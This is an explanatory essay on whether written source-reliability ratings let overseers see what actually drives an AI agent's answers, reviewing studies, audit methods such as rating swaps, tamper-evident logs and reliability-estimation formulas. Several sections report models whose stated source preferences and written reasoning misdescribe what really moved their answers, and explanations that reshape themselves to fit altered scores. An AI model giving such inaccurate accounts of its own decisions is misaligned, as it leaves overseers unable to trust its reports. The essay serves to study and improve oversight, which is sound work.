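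## Would written ratings show an overseer what moves the agent?

A rating of 0.90 for Marlow Votes gives an overseer information about the site, but it shows what moves the agent only if changing the rating would change the agent's answers. Three studies from 2026 give reason to doubt that it would. Language models have strong unwritten preferences among sources, and they sometimes describe those preferences wrongly when asked.

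### When the worse item wins

The largest of the three, *Source Preference in the Wild*, tested agents that ran their own searches. Song, Park and colleagues gave 12 models 4,822 requests for products, hotels and academic papers. Each agent wrote a search query, received up to ten results with a title, a snippet of text and a web address, and selected the ones to show the user.

An agent might select Walmart's products more often than eBay's because they fit the requests better or appear higher on the page. To control for fit, the researchers had another language model, which couldn't see the sources, decide which of the user's requirements each item met. They then compared items from different sources that met the same requirements. To control for position, they showed each list in every rotation, so that each item appeared once in each position, and compared two items only when they were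 in the same position.

They turned these comparisons into a rating β for each source, much as a league table ranks teams that have played different opponents. The average source has a β of zero. A source's preference score is

τ = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1 + ν·e^(β/2))

where ν reflects how often an agent treats two items alike by selecting both or neither. A τ of 0.10 means that the agent should select items from this source 10 percentage points more often than equally suitable items from an average source.

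Every model favoured some sources in all three domains. Among the four most common sources in each domain, 110 of the 144 model-source pairs showed a clear preference for or against the source, with a median of +15 points for favoured sources and −18 for disfavoured ones. The models largely agreed. All 12 favoured Walmart and ten favoured Booking.com, while only two favoured Target and half avoided Expedia.

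The researchers then compared pairs in which one item met one more requirement than the other, and counted the cases where the agent selected only one of the two. When the worse item came from a favoured source and the better one from a disfavoured source, the agents chose the worse item 68% of the time, at the median across models and domains. They chose it 2% of the time when the sources were swapped, and 19% of the time when both sources were neutral.

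Two further tests looked at whether the source's name itself has an effect. In the first, hiding web addresses and source names weakened the preferences. Showing the addresses and names again raised scores for favoured sources by an average of 5.8 points and lowered scores for disfavoured ones by 5.9. In most models, the web address alone accounted for over 80% of the change. In the second test, the researchers swapped the addresses of two equally suitable items. Llama-4-Maverick chose a product 82% of the time when it carried the favoured shop's address and 18% when it carried the other shop's. For GPT-5.4-nano, which had the smallest effect in shopping, the split was about 60 to 40. The effects for hotels were smaller, and for three models they were not clearly different from zero.

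These preferences are not arbitrary. Among common sources, the favoured ones tended to be those whose items met more requirements in general, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.78. A preference of this kind works rather like a trust rating that the model picked up in training and keeps to itself. It can even be sensible. One agent had to find a Star Wars shirt for under $50, and neither listing gave a price. It chose the Walmart listing over the eBay one because of "typical Walmart pricing". But the preference mostly survived when the guess was no longer needed. After the researchers added the same acceptable price to both listings, Qwen3.5-27B still chose the favoured shop about 94% of the time, down from 96%. (Tulu-3-8B, a smaller model, fell from 88% to 59%.)

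The study covered shopping, hotels and papers, and the agents saw only snippets, so the 68% doesn't carry over to conflicting ballot deadlines. But an overseer reading a log of these searches couldn't tell when an agent had chosen between two items because of a web address.

### The same article under another name

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested 12 models, including GPT-4.1-Mini and several small open models. They showed the models pairs of news stories or papers that had the same meaning but different source names. The larger models had stronger source preferences. Song and colleagues likewise found stronger preferences in newer models within the Qwen and Llama families, so the problem may not go away as models improve.

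The models' preferences depended on the subject. Papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of their comparisons when they were about medicine and 19% when they were about computer vision. Products labelled Best Buy won 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. This is good evidence for leaving trust to the model's judgement, because a single stored score for the journal would have missed the difference. But the judgement was uneven, and for papers on computational linguistics the models ranked *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, above WMT, a conference on machine translation.

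The form of a source's name also mattered. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons when it saw the full name, but in only 53% when it saw the service's handle on X. A ratings file with one entry for the Associated Press would at best describe the model's preference when it sees the full name.

Khan and colleagues then tested the models on real news about 3,855 events. For each event, a model chose between three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names between the articles noticeably changed which articles the models chose. Telling the models not to favour any outlet made little difference and sometimes strengthened the preference.

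Other instructions did work. When the researchers told GPT-4.1-Nano to prioritise price, it chose the cheapest seller on Amazon 70% of the time instead of 48%. Song and colleagues likewise found that telling agents a shop's address had nothing to do with its prices changed their choices by at most 1.3 points, while telling them the disfavoured shop was usually cheap cut the favoured shop's share by between 7 and 23 points. Models seem better at using a new claim about a source than at setting aside an old preference. That is mildly encouraging for written ratings, since a rating is a new claim, but the old preference will still influence the answer alongside it.

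### What models say about their sources

A developer could fill a file of ratings cheaply by asking the model which sources it trusts. *Whose Facts Win?* tests whether the answers would match the model's behaviour. Schuster, Gautam and Markert wrote 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and organisations, and attributed them to invented government agencies, newspapers, individuals and social media users. Since the facts and the sources were both fictional, none of the 13 open models could know which fact was right or have met the source before. The researchers measured how likely a model was to give answer A, first without sources and then with them:

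SP = P(A | with sources) − P(A | without sources)

A positive SP means that the source attached to A attracted the model more than the source attached to B.

The models preferred government agencies most, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both government agencies and newspapers to either individuals or social media users. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

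Repetition could reverse this order. When models saw a government agency's version once and one social media user's version twice, they shifted towards the user by an average of 30 points, enough for every model to side with the user. Two different users posting identical versions had about the same effect, 34 points. But when both users' names stood above a single copy of their version, the shift was only 6 points. Seeing the text again moved the models much more than the number of people behind it did. A prompt that told them to assess the sources and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order.

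Suppose the Marlow County notice gives October 27 as the ballot deadline, and a resident's post gives October 31. The agent's file rates the county far above the resident, but if the search returns the post twice, the agent may still answer October 31. An overseer who relies on the file to explain that answer will miss the effect of the repetition.

Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. They compared 13 models on 15 kinds of comparison, and the stated preference matched the model's behaviour in 139 of the 195 cases and significantly contradicted it in 38. For example, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B tended to side with younger people over older ones when facts conflicted, but rated older people as more credible when asked. The models' stated preferences were also more alike than their behaviour, so the models may simply have been giving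 the conventional answer.

Khan and colleagues found that the match between the source rankings models stated and the ones they acted on varied widely by model and type of source. When asked directly, GPT-4.1-Mini seemed to favour news accounts with fewer followers, but in practice it gave more weight to accounts with more followers.

A file made from such answers would be right more often than wrong, but an overseer couldn't tell which fifth of the entries to ignore. Schuster and colleagues had their models answer with a single letter and no reasoning, and most of the models are small and now fairly old, so it is reasonable to hope that a newer model that reasons before answering would do better.

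### Doubts that change nothing

The evidence on reasoning is not very comforting. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, a workplace discussion in which four sources disagreed about a number. In one version, most of the discussion puts a company's customer retention at about 82%, but an analyst says 49%, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.97% to 49.03%. That interval is impossible with a sample of 2,400 customers, which would give one about four points wide.

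When the models reviewed the retention claim by itself, they identified this flaw at least 95% of the time, though they also criticised sound claims under the same prompt. In the discussion, they mostly didn't challenge it. The five models whose reasoning the researchers could read questioned the interval in 12% to 29% of cases. When they questioned it, they still endorsed the analyst 48% to 77% of the time.

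Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in one case that the interval was suspicious and that something seemed off. It then decided to give the analysis "significant weight" and estimated 52% to 55%. Pradhan and Goley measure a source's influence as

SPI = (ŷ − c) / (a − c)

where ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the source's figure and c is the average of the others. Taking the middle of Sonnet's range, this is (53.5 − 82) / (49 − 82), or 0.86. The analyst had 86% of the influence, in an answer whose written reasoning called the analyst's main statistic suspicious. Across all the tests, adding impossible statistics to a plausible method increased a source's influence by about 74% as much as adding valid ones.

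More specific instructions didn't fix this. Even a checklist of the exact errors to look for, when it lowered trust at all, tended to lower it for valid statistics as well as impossible ones.

A written explanation can also change to fit whatever score it is given. In *TRACE*, Chandra, El Filali and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one model scores the reliability of a web text and a second model explains the score. When they altered the score before passing it on, for instance from 0.3 to 0.8, the explanation changed to match in 89% of cases. They present this as a sign that the two parts of the system are aligned, but it should worry an overseer, because a mistaken score would come with reasons that fit it just as well.

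A rating or doubt that a model merely writes down may therefore be weak evidence of how the model reached its answer. Chua's procedure, in which a model reports the result of each check on a publisher, may have the same problem.

### Does a model follow a number it is given?

Ratings from a reviewed file are different because the agent reads them before it answers. Researchers can use a formula to test whether it then gives them the right weight.

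Suppose a source answers a question with four options, is right with probability r, and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. It names option X with probability r if X is right and (1 − r)/3 if another option is right. By Bayes' rule, the source naming X should multiply the odds on X by the ratio of these probabilities, 3r/(1 − r). For a source that is right 25% of the time, the ratio is 1, so its answer should leave the odds unchanged. At 95% the ratio is 57, and at 5% it is about 0.16, so the source's support should count against X. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should make the odds 361 times higher.

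Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, tried this with two very small models. The odds rose by a factor of about 4.3 in Qwen 3.5-2B and 1.5 in Gemma 4 E2B. Both models moved towards the source's answer even when the prompt said the source was never right, and moved slightly towards it when the prompt described the source as a malicious actor trying to mislead them. Measuring this took hundreds of runs per question, which is why the researchers kept to small models.

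In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) tested larger models. They first asked each question plainly, then added that a source with a stated accuracy had chosen an option, which was always wrong. The table shows how often a model that had answered correctly switched to the source's answer.

| Stated accuracy of the source | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemma-4-31B | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-32B |
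|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.6% | 1.3% | 7.4% | 27.3% |
| 50% | 2.1% | 8.8% | 7.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 20.3% | 58.6% | 9.6% | 25.9% |

Gemma followed the number closely, while Claude responded only when it was 90%. The number hardly affected GPT-5.4, which usually kept its own answer, or Qwen, which switched about a quarter of the time whatever the number was.

It isn't obvious which model behaved best. A model that is sure of its answer should keep it, and Ravikiran and Vohra warn against reading the switches as misplaced trust. But GPT-5.4 had answered only 46% of the questions correctly by itself, so it probably should have given more weight to a source that is right 90% of the time. The models also had to answer immediately, and reasoning first might change the results. An overseer can learn from the table that the same file of ratings could affect four agents in four different ways,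 but she can't work out from the file how it will affect each one.

### Applying the ratings outside the model

The most certain way to make ratings count is to have ordinary software apply them. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, do this when choosing which documents the model will read. They multiply each document's similarity to the question by a reliability value for its type of source:

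score(q, d) = sim(q, d) × λ(s)

Suppose a blog post matches the voter's question with a similarity of 0.85 and the county's notice with 0.70. If their reliability values are 0.40 and 0.95, multiplying similarity by reliability gives the blog post 0.34 and the notice 0.67, so the notice ranks first. Anyone can check why by repeating the multiplication. In a test on 120 health documents, the share of suitable documents among the top five rose from 48% to 72%. That is a tiny collection, and the researchers assumed that the system could recognise poor sources from their descriptions.

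The multiplication explains only which pages the model reads. Once the model has both the blog and the notice, its own preferences determine which one it relies on, and it can still choose the page that the software ranked second. Source names make those preferences harder to detect, because the reliability value and the model's preference for familiar names would both favour the same sites, and the log would show only the reliability value.

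Software can also choose the answer. The model extracts a date from each page, preferably without seeing whose page it is, and the software picks a date by a vote weighted by the ratings, as in Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*. In that design, the ratings explain the choice, because an overseer can repeat the sum and see which rating, if different, would have changed the result. She still has to check that the model copied the dates correctly.

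Adding up sources' votes leaves out the judgement that supporters of implicit trust want to keep. The total won't reflect that a page dates from 2022, or that one page copied another, unless a programmer planned for it. Voting also needs answers that software can compare, so it suits questions about ballot deadlines, drug doses and prices, but not a voter's question about why two candidates disagree about a new road.

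### Training the model to follow ratings

Training leaves the judgement to the model and tries to make it respond to the file. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, found that the models of the time made little use of labels rating documents' credibility as high, medium or low. They trained several models on about 15,000 examples with labelled documents, and most examples included an explanation that referred to the labels. On news questions where at least half of the articles were fake, Mistral-7B scored 0.32 with labels in its prompt, and the trained version scored 0.61.

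The gain is large, but the researchers gave every fake article a low label and every genuine one a high label. A model trained this way would presumably follow a wrong label just as closely.

Training can also reduce influences that compete with a rating. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B to give the same answer whether or not a source's text appeared twice. Together with a prompt about credibility, this cut the effect of repetition by up to 79%, while the model kept at least 72% of its original preference between sources. It also worked for kinds of sources not used in training.

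Song and colleagues found that models can learn to favor a source without being rewarded for choosing it. They trained three models to pick the better of two products from shops with made-up names. In one version, a particular shop had the better product in 80% of the 5,000 pairs. The models were rewarded only for choosing the better product, but afterwards they picked that shop between 70% and 75% of the time when the two products were equally good. When the researchers balanced the pairs, the models' existing preference for Amazon fell from between 54% and 63% to about 50%.

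Good sources have better information on average, so almost any realistic training will contain the pattern that led the agent to go by source names. Even if a developer trains the agent to follow its ratings, later training for another purpose may teach it to go by names again, and the developer can only find out by testing.

### Swapping the labels

The third remedy leaves the model as it is and checks whether the ratings predict its answers. Suppose an auditor has two equally plausible pages that give different deadlines, and the file rates the first site 0.90 and the second 0.60. If one of the two dates is right and the sites make mistakes independently, the odds for the first date are 0.90 × 0.40 to 0.10 × 0.60, or six to one. If she swaps the ratings and changes nothing else, the odds become one to six, and an agent that follows its file should switch to the second date.

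She then restores the ratings and swaps the names of the sites, keeping each rating with its page. An agent that follows the file should give the same answer as at the start. If it changes its answer, it is relying on the names. Suppose she repeats both swaps on 200 pairs, and the agent changes its answer in 60 of them when she swaps the ratings. The ratings would then determine its answer in about 30% of such conflicts, with a 95% interval from 24% to 37%.

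A test like this can also explain unclear results. In a small experiment in *ConflictScore* (2026), a model judged how trustworthy its documents were before rewriting its answers. Its score on a truthfulness test rose only from 85.03 to 85.19. The model may not have used its judgements, or the documents may have been too similar for the judgements to matter. Altering the judgements and rerunning the experiment would show which explanation is right.

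An overseer can use the same method on a single answer. If the voter complains that the agent gave her the wrong date, the overseer can rerun her question with the rating of Marlow Votes lowered from 0.90 to 0.50. The overseer should do this several times, because a model may answer differently on each run. If the answer is October 31 every time, the rating was probably not the cause, even if the agent wrote at the time that it was.

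Swap tests have limits. They can create odd pairings, such as a famous name on an unfamiliar page, that may affect how the model responds, and a test with artificial pages may not reflect how it behaves in a long search. Khan and colleagues conclude that auditors need conditions that closely resemble the agent's real work. Each new version of the model also needs a new test. Still, swapping is the only one of the three remedies that measures whether the file affects what the agent does, and the other two need it to show that they worked. Calculating the answer outside the model is safer for simple facts, but for everything else, a developer who publishes an agent's ratings should publish swap test results beside them.

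### What people do with ratings

Even a file that governs the agent's answers is useful only if somebody acts on it. The best evidence on this comes from ordinary readers. In *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality and fail to reduce misperceptions*, Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial of NewsGuard's browser extension, which puts a rating beside links in search results and social media feeds. They surveyed 3,337 people and had browsing records for 968 of them. After three weeks, they detected no average change in how much news people read from poor sources, and the labels did not reduce belief in popular false claims. The people who had been reading the most misinformation showed signs of improvement.

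Labels look more effective when people have to decide on the spot. In *Displaying News Source Trustworthiness Ratings Reduces Sharing Intentions for False News Posts*, Celadin, Capraro and colleagues (2023) report that people were less willing to share false posts when they saw a rating of the source. Their survey asked what people would do with the rating in front of them, while the browsing records show what people habitually did over weeks.

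The ratings that NewsGuard now places beside ChatGPT's citations will probably work more like the browser extension than the survey. A voter who has already read "October 31", stated confidently, has little reason to check the rating of a page she won't open. An agent could make the rating harder to miss by mentioning it only when it matters, for example when the answer depends on one poorly rated site.

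Overseers are better placed than readers because checking is their job, but they can't read everything either. If an agent consults 43 links for each question, a thousand questions produce 43,000 entries. It is more useful to check exceptions, such as answers that went against the file or that would have changed if the ratings had been slightly different. Software can find both kinds if the developer automatically reruns a sample of answers with changed ratings.

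### Logs that nobody can quietly change

An overseer also needs to know that the file she reads is the one the agent used. After a complaint about a wrong deadline, a company might lower the rating of Marlow Votes to make it look as if the agent had been wary of the site all along.

A tamper-evident log makes it difficult for a company to secretly rewrite old ratings. Each entry includes a short code, called a hash, that software calculates from the entry before it. If the company changes an old entry, it must also change the hash in every later entry to make them match. If it gives an outsider the latest hash every day, the outsider can prove that last week's ratings have been changed.

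*A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) applies a similar idea to source ratings. A blockchain is a log of this kind shared by many computers. After users give feedback on an answer, the system raises or lowers the reliability scores of the sources involved. It keeps a separate score for usefulness because the researchers noticed that models sometimes answered without using the documents. Without the separate score, a source could get credit for an answer it didn't contribute to, and the blockchain would preserve that mistake.

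EU law will soon require some AI systems to keep logs, though not trust ratings. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, and the companies that supply and use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

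These rules cover an agent that screens job applicants but probably not one that looks up ballot deadlines, because the Act's category for elections covers systems intended to influence how people vote. The Act is most specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Logs from these systems must name the database searched and the input that led to a match. That identifies the source, but Article 12 doesn't require any system to record how much weight it gave to one source over another.

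An employer could therefore comply by logging every page the agent read about an applicant, and still be unable to tell her which page kept her from getting an interview. To find out, someone would have to rerun her case with a page removed or its rating changed. The employer would need saved copies of the pages, the ratings from the time of the decision, and access to the same version of the model, which the developer may have retired by the time she complains.

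## Can a source's reliability be estimated accurately?

An agent that follows its ratings closely will also follow inaccurate ones. The most direct way to rate a source is to check some of its claims and count how many are true.

The raw share is a poor estimate when there are only a few checks. A site with three true claims out of three would score 100%, but three checks are hardly evidence that it never makes a mistake. A common correction starts by treating every reliability from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior, and then updates on the checks by Bayes' rule. If k of n checked claims are true, the estimate is

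(k + 1) / (n + 2)

A site with 18 true claims out of 20 gets an estimate of 19/22, or 0.86, and a site with three out of three gets 4/5, or 0.80.

| True claims | Estimate | 95% interval | Estimate if the next claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 0.86 | 70% to 97% | 0.83 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.80 | 40% to 99% | 0.67 |
| No checks yet | 0.50 | 2.5% to 97.5% | 0.33 |

The site with 20 checks has the higher estimate, but on these assumptions there is still a 42% chance that the site with three checks is more reliable. A record must include the number of checks because, as the last column shows, one mistake barely changes the score of the site with 20 checks but lowers the other site's score by 13 points. An agent that stored only "0.80" couldn't work out the new score. It also couldn't tell an unknown site from one with 50 true claims out of 100, since both score 0.50.

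The uniform prior is itself a rather pessimistic assumption. If about three quarters of the claims an agent reads are true, a developer could start every site as if reviewers had already found three true claims and one false one. The estimate for the site with 20 checks would then rise from 0.86 to 0.88, and the estimate for the site with three would rise from 0.80 to 0.86. Estimates based on few checks depend heavily on the prior, so a record should state the prior too.

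Counting also works only if the source's reliability stays the same. Suppose a site gets 95 of 100 claims right, then loses its editor and gets only 12 of the next 20 right. Its accuracy over all 120 claims is still 89%. Its accuracy over the last 20 is 60%, which is closer to its current reliability, but the interval runs from 39% to 78%. A developer who counts only recent claims therefore gets a more current but less precise estimate.

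### Where the answers come from

The formula treats each check as correct, but fact-checkers often disagree. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects earlier measurements of their agreement, expressed as kappa. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It was 0.38 for three fact-checkers in one comparison and 0.52 for two fact-checking outlets in another. If half the claims were true, a kappa of 0.52 would mean that the two outlets agreed on 76% of them. The paper also cites a similar statistic for ratings of whole articles' credibility, which was below 0.5 for crowd workers and at least 0.75 for experts.

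Checkers' mistakes can bias a reliability estimate as well as add noise. Suppose a checker misjudges 10% of true claims and 10% of false ones. A source that is right 95% of the time will score about 86%, because the checker wrongly rejects some of its many true claims. A source that is right 60% of the time will score 58%. The most accurate sources therefore lose the most, and more checks by the same person will narrow the confidence interval without correcting the bias.

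Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019) point out in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* that anyone who rates a source by outcomes must already trust whatever reports those outcomes, and that one can ask what justifies that trust in turn, without end. In practice, some outcomes are known well enough to rate a source by. For example, a pregnancy test's maker can compare its results with what happened months later.

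The accuracy of an estimate depends as much on which claims reviewers choose as on how well they check them. Suppose a site publishes 1,000 claims, of which 950 are true, and reviewers check 40 that look odd. If half of those are false, the site scores 50%, and the confidence interval of 35% to 65% excludes its true rate of 95%. A random sample avoids this bias but will include many trivial claims, so reviewers could sample from the claims that agents used. New claims are still hard to check because, as *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* notes, there may be little information to check them against.

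### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Checking claims by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to estimate reliability from the pattern of agreement between sources. RA-RAG, the system by Hwang and colleagues whose weighted vote came up earlier, adapts a method for combining answers from crowd workers. The developer writes a set of questions, and a language model answers each one several times, using one source's documents at a time. The system then works as follows:

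1. Give every source a weight of 1.
2. For each question, add up the weights behind each answer and provisionally accept the answer with the largest total.
3. Set each source's estimated reliability, w, to the share of its answers that match the accepted ones, leaving out questions on which it had nothing relevant.
4. Turn each w into a new weight, v = Nw − 1, and return to step 2 until the weights settle or the system reaches a set number of rounds.

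Without anyone supplying correct answers, a source gains weight if it often agrees with the accepted answers. The added weight may change which answers are accepted, and that changes the reliability estimates for the other sources.

N is the largest number of different answers the sources could give. It equals the number of sources unless the developer sets a lower limit. A source that picks one of N answers at random is right with probability 1/N, so its weight is N × (1/N) − 1, or zero. A source that does worse than guessing gets a negative weight.

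Suppose there are four sources, one with a reliability of 0.9 and three with 0.4. The reliable source has a weight of 4 × 0.9 − 1 = 2.6, and each of the others has 4 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.6. If the reliable source gives October 27 as the ballot deadline and the other three give October 31, October 27 wins by 2.6 to 1.8. October 27 is also the most likely date under Bayes' rule, with a probability of about 73% if there are four possible dates and the sources make mistakes independently.

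However, the result depends on N. In a system with nine sources, five of which have no information on the question, the reliable source would have a weight of 7.1 and the other three 2.6 each, or 7.8 together. October 31 would win. This is reasonable if there are nine possible answers, because three independent sources would be unlikely to make the same mistake. If only two dates are plausible, N should be 2, and a source with a reliability of 0.4 is worse than a coin toss. A developer who leaves N equal to the number of sources could therefore get different answers from the same evidence by adding sites that don't mention the deadline.

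### How well the loop worked

Hwang and colleagues tested RA-RAG on three collections of factual questions, using 200 questions from each to estimate reliability and 1,400 to measure accuracy. They built artificial sources from Wikipedia passages that a model had reworded and from false passages supporting nine invented wrong answers to each question. Each source covered about 60% of the questions. In the hardest test, some of the nine sources were right 90% of the time and the rest only 10%. The table shows the share of questions from one collection that Llama3-8B, a small model, answered correctly.

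| Bad sources out of nine | Ordinary RAG | Equal votes | RA-RAG | Votes weighted by true reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 3 | 50.3% | 68.6% | 71.7% | 71.9% |
| 5 | 40.9% | 55.7% | 67.2% | 67.0% |
| 7 | 29.4% | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

RA-RAG did almost exactly as well as a system that knew the true reliabilities. Its accuracy still fell as bad sources replaced good ones, but mostly because fewer sources had the right answer.

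The method based on agreement works even when seven of nine sources are nearly always wrong because each bad source chose its wrong answers at random. Two sources that were both wrong gave the same answer only one time in nine, while two that were both right always agreed. The truth could therefore be the most common answer even when most sources were wrong.

The model that reads the documents can also distort the estimates. When Llama3-8B received irrelevant documents, it still answered correctly in 26% of cases, presumably from memory, which would have credited the source with information it didn't provide. A filter that replaced unsupported answers with "I don't know" cut that rate to 4%. In a test where bad sources had few relevant documents, the filter raised accuracy from 49.0% to 53.7%.

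Querying every source would take a lot of computation when there are many, so RA-RAG queries the most reliable ones first and stops once four have returned a relevant answer. With 1,000 sources, this cut model calls per question from 1,000 to about nine and lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 76.8%.

The researchers also tested real sources: two politicians whose claims the fact-checking site PolitiFact had judged, and an X account that shares breaking news. For each claim, GPT-4o-mini read up to 20 results from Google News and judged whether the claim was true.

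| Source | Claims | Share true, according to fact-checks | RA-RAG's estimate | Claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 16.5% | 17.5% | 94.9% |
| Politician B | 104 | 60.6% | 53.9% | 93.2% |
| News account | 244 | 73.8% | 66.0% | 79.5% |

These estimates are fairly close, though two of the three are about seven points too low. The politicians' results may overstate the method's accuracy, because a news search for a claim that PolitiFact has already checked could return articles about the fact-check. The system did worse on the news account, whose recent posts had less coverage. Even the 16.5% doesn't measure how often Politician A tells the truth, since PolitiFact chooses claims that seem to need checking.

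### Copies and false majorities

Hwang and colleagues generated each source independently, so their artificial test couldn't show what happens when sources copy each other, as they often do on the web.

Suppose five sites answer 100 questions about voting. Two have careful editors, work separately and are right 90% of the time. The other three copy all their answers from one file, which is right 60% of the time. In the first round every site has one vote, so the three copies win every question and the system rates each of them 100% accurate. The careful sites agree with the copies only when both are right, so they score about 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%. With N = 5, each copy now has a weight of 4.0 and each careful site 1.7. The copies win every question again, so the estimates don't change and the loop stops. The copies end up rated 100% and the careful sites 54%, though their true accuracies are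 60% and 90%.

Counting the three copies of the file as one source would help, because the two careful sites could then outvote the file whenever both were right, which is 81% of the time. Asking more questions would not help, because the copies would outvote the careful sites on those too.

Copying is difficult to detect because independent sites also give identical answers when they are right. Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying. Two independent sites that are each right 90% of the time should both be wrong on only about one question in 100, and should give the same wrong answer even less often. If they give the same wrong answer to eight questions out of 100, one is probably copying the other, or both are copying a common source. But a developer has to know the right answers to recognise shared mistakes, so even a method designed to avoid fact-checking requires some.

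A majority can also be wrong without any copying. If a court extends the ballot deadline and Marlow Votes reports it first, ten sites with last week's date will outvote it, and the loop will count the site's best reporting as an error. (Attackers can manufacture a false majority on purpose.)

Later methods have the same problem. *CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scores documents by how close they are to each other in meaning. Several models convert each document into a list of numbers representing a point in space, and a document near most of the others gets a high score. The software then either puts the score in the language model's prompt with the document or uses it to adjust how much attention the model pays to the document. With the scores in the prompt, accuracy rose from 59.7% to 64.3% for Mistral-7B on one set of questions, but fell from 26.6% to 22.6% for Gemma-7B on another.

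Adila and colleagues acknowledge that the method can favour bad documents when more than half of those retrieved are unreliable, which they consider rare. Documents can also be close in meaning but disagree about a fact, as would two pages about the Marlow County election that differ only in the deadline. CrEst keeps no record of a source between questions, so a site that has misled the agent before can do so again.

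### Trusting whoever agrees with you

An agent could also rate a source by whether it agrees with what the agent already believes. People seem to do something similar, and it is often sensible, since someone who insists that the Earth is flat is probably unreliable on other subjects too. But an agent with a mistaken belief may give good sources low ratings, and then discount the evidence from them that could correct the belief.

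Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, examine this kind of updating. One of the models they test, by the philosopher Olsson, handles claims that are either true or false. If the agent gives a claim probability P and expects the source to be right with probability t, then after the source supports the claim, the new probability is

P′ = tP / (tP + (1 − t)(1 − P))

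The agent also updates its trust in the source. It starts with a range of possible reliabilities, x, and multiplies the weight on each by xP + (1 − x)(1 − P), where P is the probability it gave the reported claim beforehand. This formula gives the probability that a source of reliability x would make the report. The agent's trust therefore rises when a report fits its prior belief and falls when the report conflicts with it.

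Suppose the deadline is October 27, but the agent is 80% sure it is October 31, the only other possibility. The agent starts out trusting a blog and the county's website equally, with an average reliability of 0.67 for each, as in the researchers' simulations. The blog first says October 31, and then the county says October 27. Later, both repeat their dates in the same order, and the agent treats each repetition as new evidence.

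| | Belief in October 31 | Trust in the blog | Trust in the county |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| After one report from each | 80% | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| After two reports from each | 89% | 0.76 | 0.45 |

After one report from each, the agent's belief about the date hasn't changed, but it now trusts the blog more than the county. After two reports from each, it is more confident in the wrong date, October 31, and its trust in the county has fallen below 0.5, so each further county report of October 27 will make it more confident in October 31. Yet an overseer who read the file would find an orderly record in which the county had been "wrong" twice.

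The order of the reports also matters. If the county had reported first, trust after one report from each would have been 0.70 for the blog and 0.58 for the county. Merdes and colleagues find it hard to see this dependence on order as rational. An agent could avoid it by keeping all the reports and recalculating everything from its original trust, but then the revised trust would have no effect on how it judged the next report.

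In the simulations, agents received ten reports from a source and then stated how likely a claim was to be true. The researchers varied the source's true reliability and ran each combination of settings 1,000 times. Agents that updated their trust were about as accurate as agents that kept it fixed at 0.66. Without background knowledge, neither kind could learn that a source was usually wrong. Telling the agents how often such claims were generally true helped in some conditions, but large errors remained.

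Von Sydow and colleagues simulated networks of 50 agents whose evidence was right 66% of the time. Early on, agents that both communicated and updated their trust came closest to the truth. Agents that communicated but kept their trust fixed later overtook them, because some of the updating networks split into camps that treated each other's reports as evidence for the opposite view. Henderson and Gebharter show in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* that agents who reason by Bayes' rule can move apart on the same evidence just because they began with different views of their sources.

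RA-RAG is less exposed to this than a single agent judging one claim, because it compares many sources over 200 questions and starts with equal weights. But it also treats the current winner of the vote as an outcome, when it is only a belief. A trust record should therefore state how each claim was judged. The score should count a claim as true if, for example, the county's notice confirmed it, but not just because most other sites said the same. The agent's own agreement shouldn't count at all.

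### Ranking sources and stating probabilities

A rater can rank sources correctly and still misjudge how reliable each one is. Suppose three sites are right 60%, 75% and 90% of the time, and a rater scores them 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99. The ranking is correct, but the ratings are badly calibrated. Ratings are calibrated when, for example, 80% of the claims rated 80% likely are true.

The Brier score measures the error in stated probabilities. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower is better. If an agent gives ten claims from one site a probability of 0.9 each and nine are true, the score is (9 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81) / 10, or 0.09. If only six are true, the score is 0.33. Giving each claim 0.6 would then have scored 0.24. An overconfident rating can even score worse than a rating of 0.5 for every claim, which an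 agent might give if it knew nothing about the site and which would have scored 0.25 here.

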